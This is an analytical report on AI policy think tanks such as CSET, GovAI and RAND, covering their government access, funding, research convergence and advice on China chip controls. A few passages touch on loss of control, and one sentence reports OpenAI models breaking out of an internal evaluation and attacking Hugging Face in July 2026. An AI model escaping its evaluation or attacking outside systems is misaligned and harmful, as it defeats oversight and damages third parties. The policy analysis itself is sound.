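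In 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* identified two Horizon fellows who had worked on export controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks also had a fellow in his office when he introduced a bill to give American buyers of advanced chips priority over foreign ones. His office would not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. The article counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon said it took no policy positions and that host organisations directed the fellows' work.

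In April 2026 the Washington Examiner extended the charge to Matheny and Buchanan, saying that they had pushed for policies Anthropic supported. The dates are evidence against Anthropic as the motive. Khan's proposal appeared in 2019, before Anthropic existed, and Anthropic's letter urging the government to keep export controls dates from 2025. In September 2023, more than a year after leaving the White House, Matheny joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic. Buchanan told the paper that he had broken no law or ethics rule, and that he took orders only from Biden and the president's senior aides. He added that Trump had also used the IPA to hire AI experts. The Examiner concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them.

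Disclosure would help whichever side is right. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that the public should know where such fellows come from. A public list of every official on loan to the government, naming their employer and who ultimately pays them, would cost very little. It would have shown immediately that Buchanan's case differed from that of a fellow paid with a donor's money.

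### Did the frame or the location open doors?

CSET's people went furthest into the American government. CSET frames AI as a national security issue and is based in Washington, and comparing it with think tanks that share only one of these traits, or neither, helps separate their effects.

| Frame and place | Organisations | Access on record | What complicates the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security, Washington | CSET, CNAS | White House posts, testimony and briefings for CSET | CSET's large budget and well-connected founders |
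| Catastrophic risk, Washington | IAPS, Center for AI Policy | Private briefings; hundreds of meetings in Congress | Both were new and much smaller |
| Catastrophic risk, Britain | GovAI, CLTR | Prime Minister's adviser, secondments and EU code for GovAI | GovAI's best-placed alumna came through OpenAI |

The Center for AI Policy made the catastrophic-risk argument in Washington in its plainest form. It launched in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. It was an advocacy group rather than a think tank, and its tax status let it lobby for particular laws. At the start, it said it wanted to give the American government a "stop button for AI", including emergency powers to shut down development.

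The Center for AI Policy had held 406 meetings with congressional offices by the spring of 2025, according to its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe. He also reported that three offices had accepted the group's edits to draft bills, though none of those bills passed. Some staffers had never heard that AI might cause a catastrophe, but they were willing to listen. These figures are the group's own, and Green-Lowe gave them in an appeal for donations. The appeal failed, and the group closed after about two years.

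The group ran out of donors while it still had congressional offices to talk to. Poor early hiring and funders' preference for research over advocacy probably both contributed to its troubles. Its record suggests that a group can warn openly of catastrophe and still get meetings in Washington, at least with staff. But there is little in that record to show whether officials would have hired such people to run policy at the NSC.

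IAPS briefs officials, but part of its work is private, so outsiders cannot compare its access with CSET's. CNAS received money from Open Philanthropy for work on the dangers of advanced AI. A spokesperson told Politico that CNAS accepts money only for purposes that fit its mission. Paul Scharre, a CNAS researcher, has argued for licensing, so a security think tank can evidently make proposals that researchers alarmed about AI risk also like.

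GovAI's experience in America shows most directly that location matters. By late 2024 it had commented on federal proposals, spoken at a Senate forum on AI and joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. A federal draft on the misuse of AI models cited its work several times. In November Cruz asked the Justice Department whether GovAI should have registered as a foreign agent. The committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* explains that the law covers people trying to influence American policy on behalf of a foreign principal. Cruz pointed to GovAI's British leadership and its "virtual office" in the United States.

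In FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*, a GovAI spokesperson said the organisation was "strictly independent" and would cooperate with the authorities if required. The department doesn't appear to have announced any action. CSET does most of the same things, and a senator could dislike its funding but could hardly call Georgetown, where it is based, foreign. GovAI's location gave Cruz a legal argument, but he also attacked its ideas, which he described as left-wing social policy.

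GovAI's focus on extreme risks seems to have helped it reach the British government. The government had hosted the Bletchley summit and set up an institute to test frontier models, so it needed people who had thought about such risks, and few British organisations employed any. Politico reported in 2023 that researchers with links to effective altruism and a focus on long-term risks largely dominated British efforts to regulate advanced AI. There is much less documentation of CLTR's access to government than of GovAI's. One of GovAI's scholars moved to CLTR in 2025.

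A think tank's location seems mainly to decide which government it can reach, and its framing helps when it matches what that government already wants. Location and framing don't explain everything, though. Matheny's earlier career and Leung's years at OpenAI would have impressed officials anywhere, and Horizon's placements in both parties suggest that busy offices will often take a capable person whose salary somebody else pays.

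Six organisations are too few to show how much founding purpose or location matters on average, though they can disprove sweeping claims. GovAI was founded on catastrophic risk and produced a prime minister's adviser, and the Center for AI Policy closed despite its presence in Washington. The comparison also lacks a British think tank founded to address AI and national security, so it can't show how well CSET's founding purpose would work outside Washington. Even with more cases, the effects of purpose and location would be hard to separate, because founders choose their location partly to suit their purpose.

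GovAI may soon provide a better test of whether location or framing matters more for access to government. After its first Washington fellowship, it planned a larger one for summer 2026 and a policy course for congressional and executive staff that autumn. If it gains access in Washington while describing AI as it did in Oxford, location will look more important. But its 2026 plans also include research on American competitiveness and on how states use AI for military purposes, so it may be changing how it describes AI as it expands in Washington.

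## How far did the organisations converge after 2023?

Since 2023, CSET and GovAI have become more alike in what they study and where they work, but their funding has diverged. The convergence is clearest in their topics. In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, both organisations took up the question of what governments should do about frontier AI.

### A shared subject in 2023

GovAI's Markus Anderljung was the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety* (2023). His many co-authors included people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One of them, Jade Leung, had helped found GovAI and then worked at OpenAI. The paper is about general-purpose models whose abilities could seriously endanger the public, for example by helping someone design a biological weapon or by evading human control.

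Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons why such models are hard to regulate. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes only after release. Users can often get round the safeguards on a released model. And abilities spread, because other people can steal, copy or rebuild a model. A regulator that waits for proof of harm may therefore find that the model is already out of reach. The paper proposes three building blocks:

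1. Experts from government, industry and academia write safety standards. Early ones would have developers assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it, base the release decision on the results and keep watching afterwards.
2. Developers register with the government and report on their work, so that officials know what is coming.
3. A regulator enforces the standards. In the strictest version, a company would need a licence to release a frontier model, or even to develop one.

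This was much closer to what officials could use than Dafoe's 2018 agenda, which mostly listed questions for researchers. A single legislature could pass these rules without waiting for a new international body. People from either tradition can also accept the phrase "public safety", since it covers both bioterrorism and AI systems that nobody can switch off.

On 12 July 2023 CSET and Google DeepMind held a workshop on the risks of frontier AI, according to CSET (2023). On 19 September CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, and RAND's Jeff Alstott discussed AI's long-term risks when they testified at a Senate hearing on advanced technology and national security. In 2019 Murdick's predecessor, CSET's first director, had told the public that AI was too primitive to justify such fears.

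But CSET did not accept the whole argument for regulating frontier AI. In his letter for that year's annual report, Murdick warned that policy discussion "can drift toward groupthink in areas such as compute and AI governance". CSET had surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and concluded that skilled people were the main resource in AI. It also claimed to have spotted early that growth in training compute was slowing. If talent matters more than chips, a rule that applies only above a compute threshold will miss some of the models that matter. The forecast of a slowdown now looks doubtful, because AI companies have kept spending heavily on chips, but it shows that CSET was willing to disagree with the people it was starting to work with.

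CSET also applied its earlier speciality, China, to the new debate. At a Senate forum that December, CSET's Huey-Meei Chang briefed senators on China's efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

### Topics in the 2025 annual reports

CSET's and GovAI's reports for 2025 show how much their subjects now overlap. The table sorts their work by subject because CSET's report is organised around seven teams and GovAI's around six workstreams.

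| Subject | CSET | GovAI |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Comparison of company, non-profit and government proposals for governing frontier AI | Outside checks on companies' safety frameworks; survey on risk thresholds; regulatory supervision |
| Automated AI research | Expert workshop in July 2025 | New workstream planned for 2026 |
| AI agents | Analysis of their opportunities and limits planned for 2026 | Shared technical systems for identifying agents and handling the harm they do |
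| Biology | New biotechnology threats; advice to a national commission | Models of how AI changes the risk of an epidemic |
| Cyber operations | AI's effect on cybersecurity; open models; cyber jobs | Models of AI-assisted worms, cybercrime and attacks on the electrical grid |
| China | Military contracts, technology transfer, chipmaking and pursuit of AGI | Roundtable on whether Britain could mediate between China and America |
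| Military use | China's and America's adoption of AI; space | New workstream planned for 2026 |
| Jobs | Supply of cyber and AI talent | Workers' exposure to AI; effects on productivity |

Every row of the table has an entry on both sides, which would not have been true in 2020. But the organisations often ask different questions about the same subject, as they do with biology. GovAI's Luca Righetti considered a scenario in which AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. He estimated that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1%, which he equates to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the 0.85-percentage-point increase gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. His reviewers reached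 similar central estimates, but all were very uncertain.

This calculation adds up risk regardless of who the attacker is or where the victims live, as one would expect from the catastrophic-risk frame. CSET's biotechnology team also studies dangerous research and has advised officials from Singapore, Sweden, South Korea and Japan on handling it together. But CSET treats biology as an industry in which a country can fall behind, as well as a hazard, and says the team's future work will include recommendations for building American leadership in biotechnology.

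The work on jobs divides in a similar way, with GovAI mostly studying how AI will affect workers and CSET mostly studying whether the United States will have the workers it needs. GovAI's researchers estimated that language models could directly affect 17% of the workforce's tasks at the average American company, and 47% if companies partly built the models into their other software. They also took part in a randomised trial on legal work, which found productivity gains of 34% to 140% on most of the tasks tested. CSET's workforce team built a tool that shows where people with cyber and AI skills train and where employers want them.

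GovAI has also taken up subjects that used to be CSET's. Its plans for 2026 include work on American competitiveness in developing and adopting AI, and on how states use AI for military purposes. It has already featured a study of when general-purpose AI could let autonomous drones operate in contested environments. One of its 2025 reports compared the cost of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. The totals were similar, which suggests that inherently lower costs are not why American companies are building in the Gulf. This finding is useful for deciding whether to allow exports of advanced chips to the region, but has little to do with the risk of extinction.

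On its website, as of September 2025, GovAI called threats to security the "central focus" of its research. "Security" is broad enough to include GovAI's original purpose. GovAI says it studies the risks AI systems pose now while looking ahead to "the more extreme risks they could pose in the future".

CSET has moved less. Only the last of its four priorities for 2026 is about security and governance at the frontier of AI. The others are the American and Chinese technology industries, the use of AI for national-security missions, and a project to draw insights from data about scientific research. Most of its 2025 report is about Chinese capabilities, military adoption, the workforce and CSET's data tools. Even its doubts about competition tend to concern how to compete well. In a September 2026 report listed on CSET's *CyberAI* page, Andrew Lohn warns that winning the AI race guarantees no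 economic, social or military benefit unless a country knows how it will turn AI into an advantage.

GovAI and CSET now overlap substantially in the topics they study, mostly because GovAI has changed. It has added several of CSET's subjects to its own, while CSET has given more attention to frontier AI but still focuses mainly on national strength.

### CSET's workshop on automated AI research

CSET came closest to GovAI's original concerns when it studied AI R&D automation, the use of AI to do the research that produces better AI. Dafoe had raised the possibility in his 2018 agenda. CSET held a closed expert workshop on the subject in July 2025, and *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) presented the results the following January.

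The experts largely agreed that leading companies already use their AI systems in research, and that each generation of systems helps to build the next. They disagreed strongly about where this leads. According to CSET, some observers see evidence that full automation is coming, and think AI could then improve very fast while people lose some of their ability to understand and control it. Others see a mundane extension of the software tools researchers have always used.

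Both sides can look at the same laboratory and disagree. In an invented example, AI takes over tasks that used to fill 80% of a research project and does them almost instantly. If people still do the other 20% at the old speed, the project can go at most five times faster. At 95% the limit is twenty times, and at 100% human speed no longer sets a limit, though chips and experiments still might. People who think the last few per cent will stay hard for AI should expect useful tools, while those who think AI will soon manage them should expect a much more sudden change. It is hard to tell from today's figures which view is right.

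In her letter introducing CSET's 2025 report, Toner said that the workshop revealed "areas of unexpected consensus", clarified where the experts truly differed and showed what further data would help. This result is modest but probably useful to officials who hear confident predictions from both sides. She also said the topic was central to conversations among AI insiders but largely absent from policy discussions. CSET was therefore raising a question that officials had mostly not asked, as it had in its 2021 papers on AI accidents.

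Automated AI research matters to both national security and catastrophic risk. If research speeds up sharply, a lead of a few months over a rival could be worth years, which a national-security analyst would want to know in advance. It would also leave less time to find out whether a system is safe. GovAI has since featured work warning that an "intelligence explosion" would compress years of progress into months. In August 2026, TIME quoted Toner on the race to automate AI research, as CSET's *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (2026) notes, so CSET has become one of the places journalists go for comment on the subject.

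### Staff

The workshop report's list of 14 authors is a good guide to how far the two circles now mix. Saif Khan, who wrote CSET's early papers on chips, was one of the organisers or lead drafters. The other authors include Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of IAPS, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. Thomas Larsen was an unlikely co-author for a centre that does not advocate policies, because he had helped start the Center for AI Policy, which once asked for a "stop button for AI".

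Toner, as CSET's director and a member of GovAI's board, also has some responsibility for the direction of both organisations.

Below that level the two staffs still look different. Several of CSET's researchers in 2025, including Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Owen Daniels, held fellowships named after Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's long-term strategy office for four decades. GovAI still relies on its fellows and scholars, and none of its senior leaders comes from defence or intelligence. The two groups know each other better and write together more often than they did, but the evidence that they hire the same kind of person is weak.

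### Location, size and audience

GovAI and CSET are coming closer together geographically because GovAI is opening an office in Washington, where CSET has remained. GovAI moved to King's Cross in central London in April 2025 and ran its first Washington fellowship that October. It then announced the Washington office, for future fellowships and for a growing group of researchers who will stay in the city.

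GovAI has also grown quickly, from about 30 full-time staff at the start of 2025 to 40, including visitors, at the end of the year. Six more joined in January 2026. Its research team of 17 would grow to between 21 and 26 if it meets its target for 2026. GovAI is now roughly two-thirds the size that CSET was in 2023, when CSET had 63 full-time staff. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, about 60% of it on staff.

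Both have also widened their audiences. Murdick wrote in CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) that the centre had broadened its network beyond American officials to include more industry leaders, philanthropists and regional policymakers. OpenMined, a nonprofit that CSET funds, helped Anthropic and the British government that year with a testing exercise using software that lets outsiders examine a company's private model without exposing its secrets. GovAI might well have backed the same project.

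GovAI wants to tailor more of its research to American policymakers. It has worked on how the Department of Labor could measure AI's effects on jobs, a task in President Trump's AI Action Plan, and intends to keep informing the plan's implementation.

The organisations have converged strongly on location but only partly on audience, and their main audiences remain distinct. CSET advises American military leaders and briefs congressional staff and security agencies. GovAI divides its attention between Britain, the EU, the United States and AI companies, and gives the companies detailed comments on their safety frameworks. In September 2025, GovAI and the British Foreign Policy Group held a discussion on how Britain could work with America, China and middle powers. CSET could research that question, but a British minister is more likely to need the answer than CSET's American audience is.

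### Funders

Money is where the two may have moved apart. In its early years, CSET had the same main funder as GovAI and received far more from it. For 2025, CSET names these donors:

| Size of gift in 2025 | Foundations and charitable arms | Companies | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million or more | Google.org | None | Craig Falls |
| $100,000 to just under $1 million | Hewlett, NobleReach and Smith Richardson | None | Eric Schmidt |
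| $15,000 to just under $100,000 | None | Leidos, Apple and Forterra | None |
| $1,000 to just under $15,000 | Bockus Brown Family | Nvidia | Richard Danzig and Joel Farquhar |

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is missing from this list, which covers only gifts made in 2025. Its absence does not necessarily mean that it had stopped funding CSET, because a donor who had promised several years of support earlier might not appear. The foundation's latest grant to CSET, $38.92 million awarded in August 2021, was for three years, and CSET said at the time that the enlarged agreement would cover the period up to 2025.

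The donor list on CSET's website is not limited to one year, and in September 2026 it still had Open Philanthropy at the top, in the band for gifts of $10 million or more. The use of the foundation's old name suggests that the entry records past gifts, though the page may just be out of date. The foundation's list of grants to CSET ends in August 2021, which is also consistent with past gifts.

The most likely explanation is that the large grant ran out and the foundation had not made another by the end of 2025. CSET had expected this, since Murdick promised in a letter in the 2023 report to diversify its funding. It is unclear whether the foundation declined to renew the grant or CSET preferred not to ask.

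The other donors may not have filled the gap. The 2021 grant was worth about $13 million a year. Even if every donor below the top band had given the maximum for their band in 2025, their total would have been less than $4.4 million, leaving about $8.6 million for Falls and Google.org to give. They could have given that much, as the top band has no upper limit, but CSET may also have been spending earlier money or running on a smaller budget. Smaller grants would have covered little of the gap. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* (2024), for example, records $275,000 to CSET for 12 months.

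GovAI has kept its main funder. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) records a grant of $2.8 million, following another in May. The June grant alone equals nearly a quarter of GovAI's spending that year. GovAI's other named funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, are also known for their interest in extreme risks.

CSET now depends more on the kinds of donor that fund other Washington security think tanks. Its donors include Leidos, a defence contractor; Forterra, which makes self-driving vehicles for the military; and Schmidt, who also funds SCSP. Google.org, the philanthropic arm of a company that develops frontier AI, gave at least 67 times as much as Nvidia, which makes its gift the first place to look for a conflict of interest. Danzig, who wrote *Technology Roulette* and whose ideas helped to justify CSET, is now a small donor.

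The foundation still funds security think tanks. In the same month as the GovAI grant, Good Ventures lists $8,324,325 for the AI Security and Stability Program at CNAS, about three times as much as GovAI received. The grant falls under the heading of potential risks from advanced AI, as CSET's grants did. Other funders may soon support work that addresses both national security and catastrophic risk. The Hewlett Foundation has announced a $100 million initiative on emerging technology and security, and wants technology companies and civil society to work together on parts of it.

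On funding, then, CSET and GovAI have probably diverged. It would take only one new grant to change that.

### RAND

RAND is the clearest example of a military research organisation taking up catastrophic risk. The change began after Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, became RAND's president in July 2022. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND grants of $5.5 million and $10 million, which let Matheny start work that no government agency had commissioned. The grants were small compared with RAND's income of hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but most of that income comes from American government agencies, which usually pay for studies they have asked for.

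RAND soon had proposals of its own. In April 2023 Matheny told a Senate committee that the government should make companies report large computing clusters and training runs. He suggested using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. RAND was also among the organisations that favoured licences for developers of the most advanced systems.

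On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI that used the Defense Production Act in much this way. Companies training models above a very high compute threshold had to notify the government and share their safety test results. In December Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft the order, and that its reporting requirements resembled what RAND had wanted. Politico also described unease inside RAND about its links to effective altruism.

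RAND's influence on the order is better documented than most, because Matheny had publicly made a similar proposal six months earlier. Reporting was also the second of the three building blocks in Anderljung's paper, so RAND was not the only source of the idea, and some of the people advising the White House would have agreed with both Matheny and the paper. The order did not include licensing, the more ambitious proposal. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

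The use of a wartime production law to oversee American AI companies combined the national security and catastrophic risk frames. The legal power came from national security, while much of the worry was about what the companies' own models might do.

RAND's later publications combine national security and catastrophic risk more openly. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, is about protecting the numbers that a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model. It lists 38 ways of stealing them and sets out five levels of security, the highest of which should stop even the most capable states. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, starts with two problems familiar to strategists, a decisive new weapon and a shift in the balance of power. The third is that AI could help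 non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, and the fourth is that AI systems could act on their own against human interests. The fifth is instability as countries compete. Most of these problems also appear in Dafoe's 2018 agenda.

At RAND, Matheny added a substantial group that treats catastrophic risk as a normal part of national security. RAND as a whole has not changed its purpose, and most of its staff work on other things, including health, education and conventional defence.

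### What caused the convergence?

The most obvious cause is that AI got better. Catastrophic risk was easy to put off when systems could barely write a paragraph, but much harder once companies were testing whether their own models could help with biological weapons. Events also began to fall under both national security and catastrophic risk. In 2025 Chinese hackers used Anthropic's tools in what CSET calls the first reported hacking campaign orchestrated by AI. The campaign concerned CSET because it involved a foreign adversary, and GovAI because the danger came from an American company's general-purpose model.

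Better models don't fully explain the convergence, because some of CSET's interest in AI risks predates them. CSET published on AI accidents in 2021 and held a workshop on language models and disinformation with OpenAI and Stanford that October, a year before ChatGPT's release. Better models also can't explain why RAND changed so much so quickly.

The shared funder explains RAND's convergence better than CSET's. RAND gained a sympathetic president and $15.5 million within about a year of each other. CSET stayed interested in frontier AI as the foundation's money ran out, holding its workshop on automated research in 2025 and making the frontier a priority for 2026, which suggests that the money was not what sustained its interest. The funder could still have had a lasting effect by helping to choose the founding team, since people can stay after a grant ends.

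That suggests the change came from staff, and at CSET mainly from Toner. Her programme of technical research grants also held workshops on managing the risks of advanced AI. She was an organiser or lead drafter of the report on automated research, and CSET adopted its new priorities while she was director. Without her, CSET might still have taken up the subject, but probably later and with fewer contacts among AI safety researchers. Staff exchange explains less about GovAI, which became interested in American competitiveness without a group first arriving from CSET.

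The change of administration is a better explanation for GovAI. The Trump administration was interested in winning at AI, building it and adopting it, and in 2025 GovAI hired people to work on export promotion, jobs and data centres. Governments on both sides of the Atlantic were dropping "safety" from the names of their AI institutes at about the same time. But GovAI was already commenting on American policy in 2024, and its budget nearly doubled in 2025, so it could afford to expand into subjects it might have liked to study before. The timing suggests that politics affected which American questions GovAI chose, but GovAI might have worked on American policy under a President Harris too.

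These causes are hard to separate because several of them applied to the organisations that changed most. RAND, CSET and CNAS all took money from Open Philanthropy, and RAND and CSET shared a director. A security think tank with neither the funding nor the staff connections would be a better test. If SCSP, for example, began publishing regularly on loss of control over AI, it would be good evidence that the technology itself was enough to change people's minds.

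## Do the two groups still give different advice about China?

People from both traditions now often support the same measures on China, especially limits on chip exports, but disagree about what to do with the advantage those measures create. Most of this advice comes from individuals, because CSET does not advocate policies and an essay by a GovAI fellow does not commit GovAI to its views.

### Selling chips to China

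The Trump administration has changed course on chip sales several times. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts how, in April 2025, the administration banned exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier controls. It reversed the ban that summer, and in December Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200. In August 2026 CSET's Sam Bresnick wrote about this mixture of export promotion and security controls in a Barron's op-ed, which CSET lists as *How America's Dizzying AI Strategy Plays Into China's Hands*.

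The security case for controls is partly about military use. In Foreign Policy in October 2025, Bresnick and his colleague Cole McFaul called military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of putting civilian technology to military use, "a reality". According to CSET, they warned that the United States might face a Chinese army with better links to civilian innovators. They relied on CSET's study of Chinese military contracts. The Cairo Review essay answers this kind of argument by saying that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection to the military.

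Both could be right. A contract with an AI vendor doesn't show that the makers of China's best models supply the army. But most of those makers let anyone download their best models for free, so the army can use them without signing a contract.

Saif Khan still makes the other part of the security case, which is about keeping a lead. According to Schneider in *The Case for DUV Controls*, Khan worked on export controls at the NSC and the Commerce Department after leaving CSET, under both Biden and Trump. He is now launching a think tank, the Center for Technology and Statecraft. Its report on deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, an older way of printing circuits than the one ASML alone supplies, projects that stopping exports of chipmaking tools now could leave China making roughly 100 times fewer AI chips than the United States by the mid-2030s. A projection that far ahead depends heavily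 on how quickly Chinese toolmakers improve, so the prediction that China would make fewer chips is more believable than the specific figure.

People worried about catastrophe can support the same controls for different reasons. Controls limit how many developers can train the most dangerous models, and they may allow more time for safety work. Luisa Rodriguez makes the second argument in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. She puts Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. She argues that the United States has more room to slow down than people think, because China could not keep up without American help. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, drew the opposite conclusion from a similar gap, saying that "every month counts".

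Suppose an American developer with a lead of six and a half months stops for three months to test its systems. If its Chinese rivals continue at the same speed, it will still be three and a half months ahead. If tighter controls stretched the lead to a year, the developer could stop for nine months and still be three months ahead. Rodriguez would want to use some of that year for safety work, while Sacks would presumably want to keep the whole lead.

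A company can also hold both views. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it "essential" that America and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments. Two months later, the company's chief executive signed a letter asking for the means to slow AI down.

The argument about fewer developers is weaker than the argument about time, because it only works if the remaining developers are careful. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal evaluation and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Controls on sales to China would not have prevented this.

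The main objection to controls is that they encourage Chinese self-reliance and destroy trust. According to the Cairo Review essay, the controls have cost chip companies and their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, China has retaliated by restricting critical minerals, and Huawei is trying to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China. DeepSeek produced strong models despite the controls.

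The evidence on self-reliance is mixed. CSET (2025) reported in its September newsletter that Nvidia was planning a powerful new chip for China and that Beijing was not interested. If China turns down American chips even when it can buy them, selling more may not keep it dependent. However, earlier controls may be the reason Beijing lost interest. China's effort to become self-reliant has also had limited success so far. CSET's Hanna Dohmen told CNBC in November 2025 that Chinese chipmaking "still lags significantly", which she attributed to controls on manufacturing equipment.

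The objection is stronger against banning chips than against banning the tools used to make them. A ban on American chips creates customers for Chinese ones, but China needs tools to make those. If Washington blocks the chips while allies keep selling the tools, China has both a reason to become self-sufficient and some of the means. Anyone persuaded by the objection could argue either for dropping the chip controls or for adding Khan's tool controls.

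### Agreements with China

In 2025 the Cairo Review essay predicted that American policy would "continue to preclude" progress on an international safety regime. That now looks too strong, because Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start talking about AI safety. Before the talks, both countries signed a set of principles on emerging technologies at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*.

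The US and Chinese governments planned to discuss AI safety in mid-September, and Domino Theory reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was expected to lead the meeting. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, at the G20 gathering. The two governments are still far from agreeing on a safety regime, but export controls did not prevent these contacts.

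Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat and a GovAI seasonal fellow, tried to find out what such talks could achieve. For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, he asked two groups to rate twelve possible topics from 1 to 5, first for the chance of meaningful progress and then for importance. Seven respondents were former American officials who had taken part in dialogues with China. The other six worked on AI safety or in "Track II" talks, which are unofficial meetings between experts.

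Both groups thought cooperation was valuable. But the former officials thought productive talks were more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The safety group was more optimistic about almost every topic. When Kimmel combined the two scores, the leading topics also included AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons, biosecurity controls on models, and dangers from non-state groups such as terrorists.

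Kimmel's sample of thirteen people, found through his own contacts, can't represent two professions. Still, the result suggests that the groups disagree more about how China behaves than about what matters, and they could study China's behavior together.

The officials have reasons for their pessimism. In 2015 the two countries promised not to support the theft of trade secrets "with the intent" of helping their companies, and neither trusted the other to judge intent. China suspended several dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. When the American defence secretary called on a crisis line during the 2023 spy balloon incident, the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel warns that a hotline for AI incidents could go unused in the same way.

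Kimmel is closer to the officials than one might expect of a GovAI fellow. He calls plans for a negotiated training pause by 2029 "wide-eyed" and thinks treaties are unlikely in the near term. He writes that China may see such a deal as a covert way to contain it, and that it dislikes the transparency that arms control requires. But he rejects the hawks' conclusion that talks are useless. He thinks Washington can leave export controls to economic negotiations, accept that the two sides will never agree on censorship, and still exchange information with China about risks that threaten both countries.

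Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), an account of a long-running dialogue with Tsinghua University, supports this view. The talks lasted through periods of high tension because both sides had an interest in them, despite not trusting each other.

Verification would be harder. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, told Liron Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that nobody yet has the technology to confirm with confidence that China has stopped. He calls a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects a deadly accident to bring the two presidents together instead, and wants enforcement tools ready by then.

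Inspections also risk transferring technology. Counting the chips in a data centre reveals fairly little, but an inspector who could see how a company trains its models might learn to copy them. Anyone who shares William Hannas's concern about China acquiring foreign technology will want inspections to reveal as little as possible.

Research into verification may be the best place for the two groups to agree, because people who want a treaty and people who expect China to cheat both need it. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington innovation policy think tank, recommended that the government use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to check compliance.

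GovAI has also considered whether Britain could help. It held a closed roundtable with the British Foreign Policy Group for 10 to 15 experts. GovAI dates the event to 11 September 2025, but the British Foreign Policy Group's *Expert roundtable* gives the date as 4 December. The roundtable drew on research by two GovAI seasonal fellows. One of them, Tiffany Perry, asked when dialogue between the United States and China would be feasible and how Britain could help defuse a crisis between them.

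Vidya Ramesh, who studied British partnerships, wanted closer integration with America on national security, and wanted Britain's work with allies such as Australia and Canada to shift from AI security towards innovation and commerce. One roundtable at an organisation founded on catastrophic risk therefore covered both mediation and national advantage. Participants thought the British government needed more expertise on China before it could do much mediating or gain much advantage. Britain does have an official channel with China. In May 2025 it held an AI dialogue in Beijing that a Chinese arms-control official co-chaired, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

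### Slowing frontier development

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing that progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down now.

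The signatories disagreed about how useful those tools would be. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The Center for American Progress pointed out that the letter did not define the mechanisms, which probably helped it attract so many signatures.

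CSET and GovAI don't appear to have taken a position on the letter, though their staff have worked on the problems it raises. CSET's *The Case for Slowing Down AI* records that Helen Toner told Vox, before the letter appeared, that the idea of an AI arms race was flawed because it assumed that whoever crossed a finish line first would win. If there is no finish line, a short delay matters less. This removes one of the usual arguments against a slowdown, though it doesn't endorse one.

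In 2025, three of her colleagues, Jessica Ji, Vikram Venkatram and Mina Narayanan, opposed a proposed ban on state AI laws, arguing in The Hill that the ban would hold back American innovation and could endanger national security.

Some companies' safety policies let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards. GovAI says its researchers identified problems with this practice. If every company has such a clause, the least careful one can set the standard for all of them. But a company that drops the clause may lose business without making the world much safer, which is why the letter calls for coordination.

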